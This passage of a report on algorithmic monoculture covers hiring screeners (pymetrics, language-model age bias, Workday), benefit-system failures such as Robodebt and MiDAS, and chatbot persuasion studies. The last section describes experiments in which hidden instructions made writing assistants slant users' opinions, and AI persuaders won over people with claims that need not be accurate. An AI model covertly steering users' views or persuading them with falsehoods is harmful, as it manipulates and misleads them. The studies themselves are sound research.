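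About 60 percent of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers had to leave out many small positions. They think the true number of affected applicants is higher. The figures don't show that any employer broke the law, because the data don't include how well anyone would have done the work.

The gaps varied a good deal, although the vendor used the same method throughout. Nearly nine in ten of the tested positions had no adverse impact on Black applicants, so sharing a vendor did not give all 156 employers the same racial bias. Differences in the staff who served as examples or in who applied could explain the variation, but the study did not test either explanation.

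### Turned down for every position

Of the people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10 percent were not recommended for any, compared with 4 percent of those who applied to ten. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, so that 4 percent is about 20 people. The figure for four positions is much more reliable because 35,712 people applied to exactly four. Most applicants (84 percent) applied to only one position, so their results cannot show whether the models agreed about them.

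To judge whether these rates are high, Bommasani and colleagues calculated a chance baseline. Suppose Ana applies to three firms. The baseline is the chance that three randomly chosen applicants, one at each firm, would all be rejected. This keeps each firm's actual rejection rate but removes any link between the decisions. If the firms reject 30, 40 and 50 percent of applicants, the baseline is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6 percent.

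For every number of applications, the actual rate of systemic rejection was above the baseline by far more than chance could explain. If every position had independently rejected 41.8 percent of its applicants, the average rate, about 3 percent of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected by all of them, as would 0.02 percent of those who applied to ten. These figures are approximate because the researchers' baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate.

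One reason for the excess is that pymetrics reused people's results. All positions had 12 games in common, and the company stored an applicant's play for 330 days. Someone who was ill or distracted while playing therefore carried the same poor results into every application for most of a year. The researchers also found 42 models in use at more than one company, although very few people applied to two companies with the same model.

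Another possible reason is that some applicants were weaker. The baseline treats all applicants as interchangeable, so any real difference in ability would also push the actual rate above it. Bommasani and colleagues tried to address this with data from an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies that used both human and automated screening. In that data, the chance baseline predicted the rate of systemic rejection well. The researchers suggest that the excess may therefore be specific to having one vendor assess everyone.

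That comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and his co-authors designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally attractive, so there were no weak candidates for every company to reject. With real applicants, systemic rejection would probably have been somewhat more common than chance would produce, even with 108 separate screening systems. The pymetrics data show that systemic rejection exceeded chance, but they don't show how much of it was a mistake.

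Bommasani and colleagues also asked what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They had pymetrics run its models on a random sample of applicants, and got results for 939 people on 495 models. At least 52 models would have recommended each person, so the models were far from identical.

Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also tested a more realistic version, which included only positions that shared at least one applicant with the positions a person had really applied for. The rate of systemic rejection would have dropped below 0.1 percent after 10 applications if decisions had been independent, but with the real models it took 25. A recommendation only gets an applicant into the pool that a recruiter considers, so finding a job could take many more applications.

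### Ten language models before and after post-training

Pymetrics trained each model on data from one employer's staff. Employers that use a general language model to read CVs lack even that source of variety. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) investigated where such models' shared tendencies come from. They tested ten openly available models from ten developers, including Google, Alibaba and Mistral, before and after post-training.

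In each test, a model read a vacancy and two short profiles and chose one person to interview. The profiles gave a name, job title, degree, graduation year and skills. The researchers made eight versions of one profile by changing only the name, to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and the graduation year, to suggest someone under 35 or over 45. They used 760 pairs of profiles from 76 occupations and asked each model 20 times about each version.

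A person counted as systemically rejected if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half of the time. This is looser than rejection by every model, and each person was compared with only one other. If each model had favoured one profile or the other at random, about 1 percent of people would have met the definition. If all the models had agreed completely, about half would have met it, since one of two people must lose. The actual rate was 5.6 percent before post-training and 17.3 percent afterwards.

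Much of that increase in agreement came from the models all becoming better at picking the more suitable person. Bone and colleagues measured how closely each profile's skills, job title and degree matched the vacancy. These measures explained 9.3 percent of the variation in the original models' choices and 16.5 percent after post-training. Employers and most strong applicants would welcome this improvement.

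But post-training also made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose the older version of a profile, relative to the younger one. Eight of the ten models shifted this way, and after post-training all ten favoured younger people, by 1 to 13 points. As a result, the systemic rejection rate was 20.1 percent for older applicants and 14.5 percent for younger ones. The researchers found no comparably consistent shift on race or gender.

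The developer of one model, Olmo, had published copies from several stages of post-training. Olmo's lean against older people doubled from 5 to 10 points when it learned from example answers, and hardly changed in later stages. Bhatia and colleagues found that models' political positions also moved most at that stage. Olmo's use of skills improved most at that stage too, so a developer can't simply skip it to remove the lean.

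The profiles were much shorter than real CVs, which may have affected the result on age. Each listed only one job title, so a model could have treated an early graduation year as a sign of slow progress. The overall rates also depend heavily on the method. When the researchers asked for a score from 1 to 10 instead of a choice between two people, systemic rejection rose from under 1 percent to about half of applicants. The results for both age and agreement pointed in the same direction in both tests, so the direction is more reliable than the rates. All ten models were small enough to run on a single graphics chip, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

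### Why a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that two firms can both switch to a shared algorithm that judges applicants more accurately than their recruiters do and end up with worse staff. So even people who would accept a few cases of systemic rejection in exchange for better hiring overall may not get better hiring.

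In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Which firm hires first is random. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own recruiter or a shared algorithm, and hires the highest-ranked person still available. The recruiters make independent mistakes. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1 to any employer. A recruiter puts the best one first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires. It uses the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by the same factor.

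| This firm uses | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| The shared algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each firm hires better people with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both will adopt it. Each then gets hires with an average quality of 2.236, below the 2.241 it would get if both firms used their own recruiters.

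The loss occurs because the firm that goes second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person. With two recruiters, one may underrate a candidate whom the other ranks first. In this example, the best candidate goes unhired 12.7 percent of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6 percent of the time when both use recruiters.

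Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that an algorithm with this effect always exists if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate must on average be better than its second. Second, a firm must do better when its rival ranks candidates less accurately, since such a rival leaves better candidates available. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model.

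These results don't hold in every model of how people make mistakes. In one common alternative, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in some cases a firm does better by copying its rival's ranking. The losses can also be small. In the example above, hiring gets worse by about a quarter of 1 percent, and in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples by about 4 percent. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, both firms gain by sharing it. An employer can't assume that a tool that did better in its own trial will improve hiring once competitors buy it, but the results are no reason to avoid accurate tools in general.

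The simulation by Kim and colleagues found both effects. When all the firms used the same randomly chosen language model, they hired the fewest applicants whom humans had rated highly. They did best when they used the newest model from each of five companies. Those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

### What stays the same when the number of jobs is fixed

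Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that systemic rejection, where every firm rejects the same person, is a poor reason to oppose monoculture, where firms share an algorithm. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whether the firms share an algorithm or each use their own. Rejection by one firm also doesn't imply rejection by the rest, because once a firm has hired its top-ranked applicant, the next firm with the same ranking hires the runner-up. Critics who say that a shared algorithm leaves more people jobless are therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that it reduces the number of jobs.

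This argument is correct but limited, and it changes how to read the earlier figures. The 0.3, 20 and 75 percent are the shares of applicants who get no interview. If each of the 20 firms has one job and there are 100 applicants, 80 will end up without a job in all three cases.

A shared algorithm can even help the people who are hired. Kim and colleagues simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 firms, each with one job. When all the firms used the same model, successful applicants got jobs at employers they liked more, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people with the time to apply widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one when the firms were independent, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

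But most screening software determines whose application a recruiter will read, not who gets the job, and the number of people who get that far is not fixed. Suppose 20 firms each interview 25 of the same 100 applicants, for a total of 500 interviews. If the firms share one ranking, 25 people get 20 interviews each and 75 people get none. If they choose independently at random, almost everyone gets at least one interview, and the average is five. The firms fill 20 jobs either way, but with a shared ranking they choose from 25 people instead of nearly 100.

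Hedden and Raghavan consider this objection, which they attribute to the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the pymetrics study. They reply that an interview usually does little for someone who doesn't get the job, apart from providing some practice and encouragement. They also argue that people whom software screens out did have a chance, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance when the season began. They then set screening aside and analyse a market in which algorithms make the whole decision.

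Their reply works well if the screening is accurate, since the extra interviews would go to people who would not be hired anyway. It works much less well if the software makes mistakes that an interviewer would notice. Recruiters who have information of their own can correct a model, but only for the applicants they see. Under a shared ranking, the same misjudged applicants never meet anyone who could correct the mistake. The number of people without jobs stays the same, but some of them are jobless because of an error that nobody had a chance to find. How often this happens depends on how accurate the screening is, which the pymetrics study could not measure.

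The number of filled jobs may also change. If 30 firms with one vacancy each all interview the same 25 people, at least five vacancies will remain open until those firms consider lower-ranked applicants. Hedden and Raghavan mention this congestion as a small caveat. Firms that notice the problem can lower their cut-off, so congestion is more likely to delay hiring than to eliminate jobs permanently.

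A shared algorithm might also leave the same people without work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance, and that separate algorithms can also keep rejecting the same person. The pymetrics system was less responsive than they assume, because it reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and a new qualification would not have changed those results. Almost a year is a long time to be out of work, especially if employers then hold the gap against the applicant.

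Hedden and Raghavan show that if we know nothing about the algorithms, a shared one is no more likely to exclude an entire social group than a mixture. But we do have evidence about language models from Bone and colleagues, whose study suggests that different models tend to favor younger applicants. If so, using a variety of models would do little to protect older applicants, since ten firms with ten different models could all prefer the younger candidate. Correcting the bias in each model would help more than persuading firms to use different ones. Hedden and Raghavan also note that bias is easier to investigate in a single shared system, because there is only one ranking to examine.

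They take more seriously the objection that a shared system may use less information. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that all relied on one imperfect estimate of each candidate hired the weakest staff. Firms with separate estimates did better, and firms that averaged all the separate estimates into one shared score did slightly better still. The amount of independent information mattered more than the number of algorithms. A vendor could in principle collect that information, but it would have to pay for many different assessments of each applicant, and each one might add little.

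A shared system may also rule out candidates too early. If the first few recruiters happen to scroll past a candidate's profile, a hiring platform may rank it lower, so that fewer recruiters see it and the platform never collects the data that would show the ranking was wrong. Lenders face the same problem of unseen outcomes, but here it affects a whole market. In further simulations, Hedden and Raghavan found that people who shared all their information failed to identify the better of two options more often than people in separate groups, because separate groups don't all have the same bad luck at the start.

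### The case against Workday

A lawsuit in California may determine when a software vendor is responsible for rejections at many employers. Workday sells human resources software that employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023. The case is the first proposed class action to broadly target the algorithms behind AI screening, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

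Mobley alleges that the software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). The plaintiffs also allege that the software discriminates against women and can screen people out based on "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment history.

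Workday says these claims are false. It says that its tools look only at qualifications, that it tests them for harm to protected groups, and that they do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else." Whether that last claim is true depends partly on how closely its customers' recruiters follow the software's advice, which varies greatly in the experiments on human review.

Claims Journal reports that the judge, Rita Lin, refused to dismiss the case in 2024. On June 22, 2026, she rejected most of Workday's objections to later additions to the lawsuit. Workday had argued that California's discrimination laws do not cover people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere. Lin held that the laws can cover them because the alleged conduct took place at the company's California headquarters. She also allowed the federal claim about proxies for disability, but dismissed a claim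 about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure to add it. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

Mobley's 100 rejections don't settle that question either. If each employer had independently interviewed a quarter of its applicants, 100 rejections in a row would be almost impossible by luck alone. But if each had interviewed only 2 percent, about 13 percent of applicants would have been rejected 100 times in a row by luck alone. An applicant can also be rejected repeatedly because of a weak application, or by recruiters who never looked at a score.

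The records of Workday's customers would be stronger evidence, because they could show how often the software advanced similarly qualified people of different ages, races and disability statuses. The plaintiffs would need those figures for each position, because if Workday's results resemble those of pymetrics, an average over all customers could look acceptable even if some customers were turning away far more people from one group.

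## Mass errors in government benefit systems

People who claim unemployment or childcare benefits usually have only one agency to deal with, whereas a job applicant rejected by one employer's software can try another employer. The agency applies the same procedure to everyone. In Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan, such procedures led governments to demand money from tens or hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing.

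Two of the three systems made decisions using simple rules, without machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme divided people's income evenly across the year, and Michigan's MiDAS followed fixed chains of questions. The Dutch tax office used machine learning, but only to choose which files its staff would examine.

| | Robodebt, Australia | Childcare benefits, Netherlands | MiDAS, Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
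| Method | Simple rule | Machine learning to pick files, then a strict repayment rule | Simple rules |
| Aim | Budget savings | A crackdown on fraud | Automation of claims |
| Period | July 2015 to November 2019 | Risk model from 2013 to 2019, harsh recoveries from earlier | October 2013 to August 2015 |
| People affected | About 433,000 | Roughly 40,000 parents recognised as victims by 2025 | About 40,000 accused, many wrongly |
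| Who raised the alarm | Recipients, welfare groups, tribunal members | Parents' lawyer, journalists, members of parliament | Claimants, reporters, agency staff |
| Money returned | A$751 million in refunds, plus compensation | At least €30,000 per recognised parent | About $21 million in refunds, plus a $20 million settlement |

### How averaging created a debt

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earn each fortnight, so that people get help when they have no work. Tax records show only what an employer paid over a longer period, often a year. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains that Robodebt divided that amount evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

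Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefits. She reports all her income correctly. Her employer reports to the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 that year. Robodebt divides this by 26 and counts A$1,000 as her earnings for every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit. A simplified benefit might pay A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The woman was entitled to the full A$500, but at her averaged income of A$1,000 she would have been entitled to only A$50. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. The scheme could add a 10 percent penalty, which would bring her bill to A$6,435. Averaging also understates her income in the half-year when she worked, but that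 doesn't reduce her debt because she claimed no benefits then.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, so the errors fell on people with casual, seasonal or interrupted work. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, points out that students were also exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. This bias was an error against a known truth, since payslips could show what a person had earned. It could also produce a gap between groups, even though the rule didn't use age, sex or race.

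### Savings that depended on finding debts

The government that introduced Robodebt had promised to control spending. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". In an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme traced it to this political climate. In its 2015 budget, the government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt.

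The estimate started from 866,857 cases, over a three-year period, where tax records and declared income differed. Until then, staff had reviewed about 20,000 such cases a year, choosing those with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. The planners assumed the remaining cases also contained large debts. The Royal Commission pointed out that a difference doesn't prove an overpayment, and that the earlier reviews had probably already found most of the overpaid money.

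The government had therefore counted on the debts before anyone established that they existed. This made the scheme less likely to correct false debts, because each one counted towards the savings until the recipient disproved it, while an investigation that cleared someone took staff time and brought in nothing. The scheme also looked only for overpayments. A budget goal can bias a system in this way even if no official dislikes the people it harms, much as predicting costs disadvantaged Black patients in the health care algorithm.

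A government has good reason to recover overpaid benefits, and some of the people who received letters did owe money. The 2021 court summary mentions about 13,000 people who had a real debt but had paid more than they owed. Robodebt was flawed because it demanded money without evidence that could distinguish people who owed money from those who owed nothing.

### What Australian officials knew

Officials had the information they needed to stop the scheme before it began. In late 2014 the social services department's lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

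Frontline staff could do less under Robodebt than under the old system, in which a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, managers told these officers to send people to a website, which the officers themselves struggled to use. The scheme's designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

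In the 2021 case, the judge thought incompetence was a more likely explanation than conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, and claimants used them to allege that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. The government settled, so no trial tested the allegation. But the judge who approved the settlement wrote in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) that the lack of a legal basis was certainly clear by 2017, and the scheme ran for more than two years after that.

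The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion and collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 people. In 2020 it promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. It later paid A$112 million under the first settlement and agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million under the second, including A$475 million in compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the two settlements plus all the debts claimed, so it seems to include about A$1 billion the government never collected.

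About 125,000 people have registered for the new compensation. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says payments should arrive before the end of 2026. Under the court's slower timetable, fixed payments of A$1,000 or A$1,750 are due to be finished by February 2027 and individually assessed claims by July 2028. Some people will therefore be paid more than a decade after the scheme began.

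### Nationality in the Dutch risk model

Dutch parents receive childcare benefits in advance, and the tax office checks afterwards whether they were entitled. In 2013, news that gangs had used Bulgarian citizens to collect Dutch benefits led politicians to demand a crackdown. Amnesty International (2021) reports in *Xenophobic Machines* that the tax office's anti-fraud work also had to recover enough money to cover its costs. As in Australia, staff had a financial reason to treat a doubtful case as a debt.

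The tax office introduced its risk model in the same year. The model learned from earlier examples of correct and incorrect applications and gave new applications a score between 0 and 1. Staff then examined those with the highest scores.

The model used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as an input. The office could legitimately use some of this information to check eligibility, because a foreign parent must live in the country lawfully to qualify. But the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the office did not need nationality to estimate risk, and that using it for this purpose was discriminatory. Two parents whose applications differed only in nationality could get different scores, and the foreign parent could face an investigation that the Dutch parent avoided.

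According to Amnesty, the caseworker who received a flagged file got no explanation of the score. With an explanation, the caseworker could have asked for a missing document that had raised the score, or ignored the part of the score that came from nationality. Instead, the caseworker knew only that the system had flagged the parent as suspicious, which invites automation bias and gives even a careful reviewer no reasons to check.

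The model selected the files that staff examined, but a separate rule caused most of the financial damage. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare bill, the office reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and was €200 short on their own contribution could have to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. A fair risk model would have spread these demands more evenly among nationalities without making them any less harsh.

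Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for parents who used one childminding agency, began challenging the tax office in 2014. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax office, advised that it had acted wrongly towards these parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament kept pursuing the case. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month.

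### Michigan's automatic accusations of fraud

Michigan made the same averaging error as Australia, but it also used software to accuse people of fraud. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The agency wanted it to decide as many parts of a claim as possible, according to an appeals court ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, available on FindLaw. The system cost $47 million, Courthouse News reports.

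According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS spread a worker's income for a quarter over every week, even if the worker had truthfully reported no income in some of them. If the result conflicted with the worker's claim, MiDAS sent a multiple-choice questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. Certain answers, or no answer, led to a finding of fraud. The worker then had 30 days to appeal. After that, the system could seize tax refunds and take money from wages.

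Fraud requires intent, so a wrong income figure could not prove it, even if the worker had been overpaid. Someone who had moved and never saw the questionnaire got the same fraud finding as someone who had lied. By the following year the agency had recorded nearly 27,000 fraud cases, according to Metro Times.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* reports that some staff objected. Stephen Geskey, who led the policy unit, testified that he had recommended changing the rules for finding fraud but that his advice "went unheeded". The head of the unit that collected overpayments had no power to stop a collection, and her staff told people who phoned to dispute a decision to hang up and call customer service. The opinion also reports that the agency's director switched off automatic fraud decisions around August 2015,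 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. She still argued to the U.S. Labor Department that federal rules had allowed the automatic decisions.

The agency later reviewed about 50,000 cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported an error rate of 93 percent in those that the computer had decided alone. Staff had been involved to some degree in about 28,000 others. The agency had reviewed 14,454 of these by May 2017 and reversed 47.5 percent, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaging accounted for 72 percent of the reversals.

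The two rates suggest that staff caught some mistakes, although the cases they handled may also have been different. The error rate was still very high in the cases with human involvement. The reversals show that the agency had called people frauds without adequate evidence. They don't prove that all of these people had reported their income correctly, because the agency reversed the averaging cases unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers didn't.

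The state has since refunded about $21 million and agreed in 2022 to a separate $20 million settlement. In the federal case, the appeals court gave Geskey and the former director immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that such notices would violate the Constitution. It did not decide whether they had. The court also noted that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money.

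### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

In a manual system, an error can affect only as many cases as staff can handle. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, Australian officials would have needed 43 years to review the 866,857 cases. In September 2016 Robodebt began sending 20,000 letters a week, enough to cover the same number of cases in 43 weeks. Each additional letter cost almost nothing, so the department had little reason to leave out people who probably owed nothing or very little. The Royal Commission noted that nobody knows how many of the debts were too small to cover the cost of recovering them.

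Robodebt made checking no easier for recipients, who had to find evidence of what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their former employers had closed or wouldn't help. Before Robodebt, the department had to gather this evidence itself and could legally require employers to provide it. The scheme moved that work to recipients, who were much less able to do it.

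Making recipients prove they owed nothing also meant that people who didn't respond were given a debt. In Robodebt's 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact, so at least 60 percent would have faced a debt based on averaged income. Some of those who didn't respond had moved, and others didn't understand the letter. People who did respond could also end up with such a debt, because many confirmed that the annual income on the screen was correct without being warned that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts from averaging, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online process.

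In Michigan, too, an unanswered questionnaire counted against the worker, and the state auditor found that the agency needed to explain its accusations more clearly, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In the Netherlands, parents had to prove they had paid for childcare, often without knowing which document was missing.

Complaints should have exposed the shared error, but the agencies dealt with them one at a time. Members of an Australian tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging income could not by itself prove a debt. The department followed each ruling for the person who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, and the lower level's decisions were not public, so other recipients could not cite them.

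The department did the same in a 2019 court case. Government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the debt of the woman who had sued. The department then recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on the method. It took a second lawsuit and an opinion from the government's most senior legal adviser to make it give up averaging. Correcting an individual case helps that person, but it also removes the person with the most reason to keep challenging the method.

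Official oversight can fail in a similar way. Australia's ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017, accepted the department's explanation and reported that the system calculated accurate debts from the available information. This was true only in that the software did the division correctly. Ministers then cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was sound.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

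With these failures in mind, Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system for welfare applications, called Smart Check, which MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* examined in 2025. The city trained a model on about 3,400 earlier investigations to predict which applications deserved a closer look. It used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city chose a model type that shows how much each characteristic adds to a score, so caseworkers could learn why the model had flagged someone, which caseworkers at the Dutch tax office could not do with their system.

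Although the model did not use nationality, in tests its first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The city then gave different weights to the training examples, which reduced this gap on past data. But when it tried the model on new applications for three months in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men.

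The model also flagged more people for investigation than the city's caseworkers did and was no better at choosing them, so the city ended the project in November 2023. A three-month pilot involves few cases in each group, and chance may explain part of the reversal. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a fairness test that uses only past cases. It also shows that fairness testing can work, because the city found the problem before it adopted the model.

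In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In December 2024, the Guardian reported that the department's own analysis from that February had found statistically significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Details about which groups fared worst were withheld from the released version. The department said it had no immediate concerns about discrimination, partly because a member of staff always makes the final decision. Reviewers in Michigan missed many errors, so judging this defence requires knowing how often staff clear flagged people from each group.

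### Human discrimination and the record a rule leaves

Discrimination can continue after a model is stopped, because the people who replace it may discriminate too. Some of the worst conduct in the Dutch affair involved no model. Amnesty describes how staff suspected 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality of fraud, then investigated all of the roughly 6,000 Ghanaian applicants because they shared that nationality. In Amsterdam, the model learned from investigations that people had chosen to open, so some of its initial bias may have come from those people's choices.

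A manual system would probably have harmed fewer people in Australia because it was slower, but its errors might also have been harder to correct. Because Robodebt applied one rule, the government could search its records for every debt that used averaging and refund people who had never complained. Michigan could similarly trace most of its reversals to one practice. If hundreds of officers had each guessed people's income, a reviewer would have had to reconstruct their reasons case by case.

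Dutch officials have had to assess tens of thousands of parents individually because staff made many different decisions about their files, and the work was still going on in 2025. An error that comes from a shared rule is easier to find and undo, but only if someone with the authority to stop it looks at the records. For four years, Australia's government had the records it needed but kept sending letters.

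## Chatbots that influence the views and writing of millions

An Australian who received a false debt letter could see that something had gone wrong. But someone who asks a chatbot to explain a policy or improve a letter usually gets a usable answer, even if it leans to one side. The chatbot hasn't refused them anything, so they have nothing to appeal, and an auditor has no selection rate to calculate. A few models could push very many people slightly in the same direction.

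OpenAI says more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week and over 100 million of them pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (December 2026). In February the company had reported 900 million weekly users. The real number may be lower, because someone with two accounts or devices can be counted twice, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out. But the figure excludes people who use only other chatbots.

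### Suggestions that change the writer's opinion

An early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), tested whether a slanted writing assistant changes what people think as well as what they write. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on the older OpenAI model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of these people, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad.

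People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the view it promoted as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those who used the assistant favourable to social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted opinion about as far in the other direction. Each shift was about 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary).

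Laziness explains only part of the assistant's effect on the posts. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without any help and took 11.5 percent entirely from its suggestions. Those who spent four to six minutes on the post still leaned towards the assistant's side, though less than those who wrote faster.

Few people noticed the slant. Only 10 percent of those whose view the assistant shared said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 percent of those it contradicted. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the slant strong and chose a subject on which few people have fixed opinions, so the experiment shows what a strongly slanted assistant could do rather than what an ordinary one does.

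A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, who also worked on the 2023 experiment, has since tested more divisive topics. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, describes two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants moved about half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, even if they had not accepted its text (the figure is from Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*).

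Most participants again failed to notice the bias. Naaman told Scientific American that the researchers had warned people about it before or after they wrote, and that "nothing helped." The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. One explanation is that people come to believe what they have just written. If people who accepted none of the suggested text also changed their opinions, reading a suggestion while forming an opinion probably has an effect too.

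### AI against debaters and canvassers

A chatbot can also argue openly for a position. In a 2025 experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that chatbots often moved opposition voters by 10 points or more across experiments in four countries.

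*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used four experiments with 6,923 people to test whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved average agreement, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

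| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| People recruited at random online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13–14 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in its conversations also fell, from about 37 to 12.

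Those claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and how strongly participants felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were false. The audience's own judgment would therefore do little to stop someone from using a chatbot to spread a falsehood.

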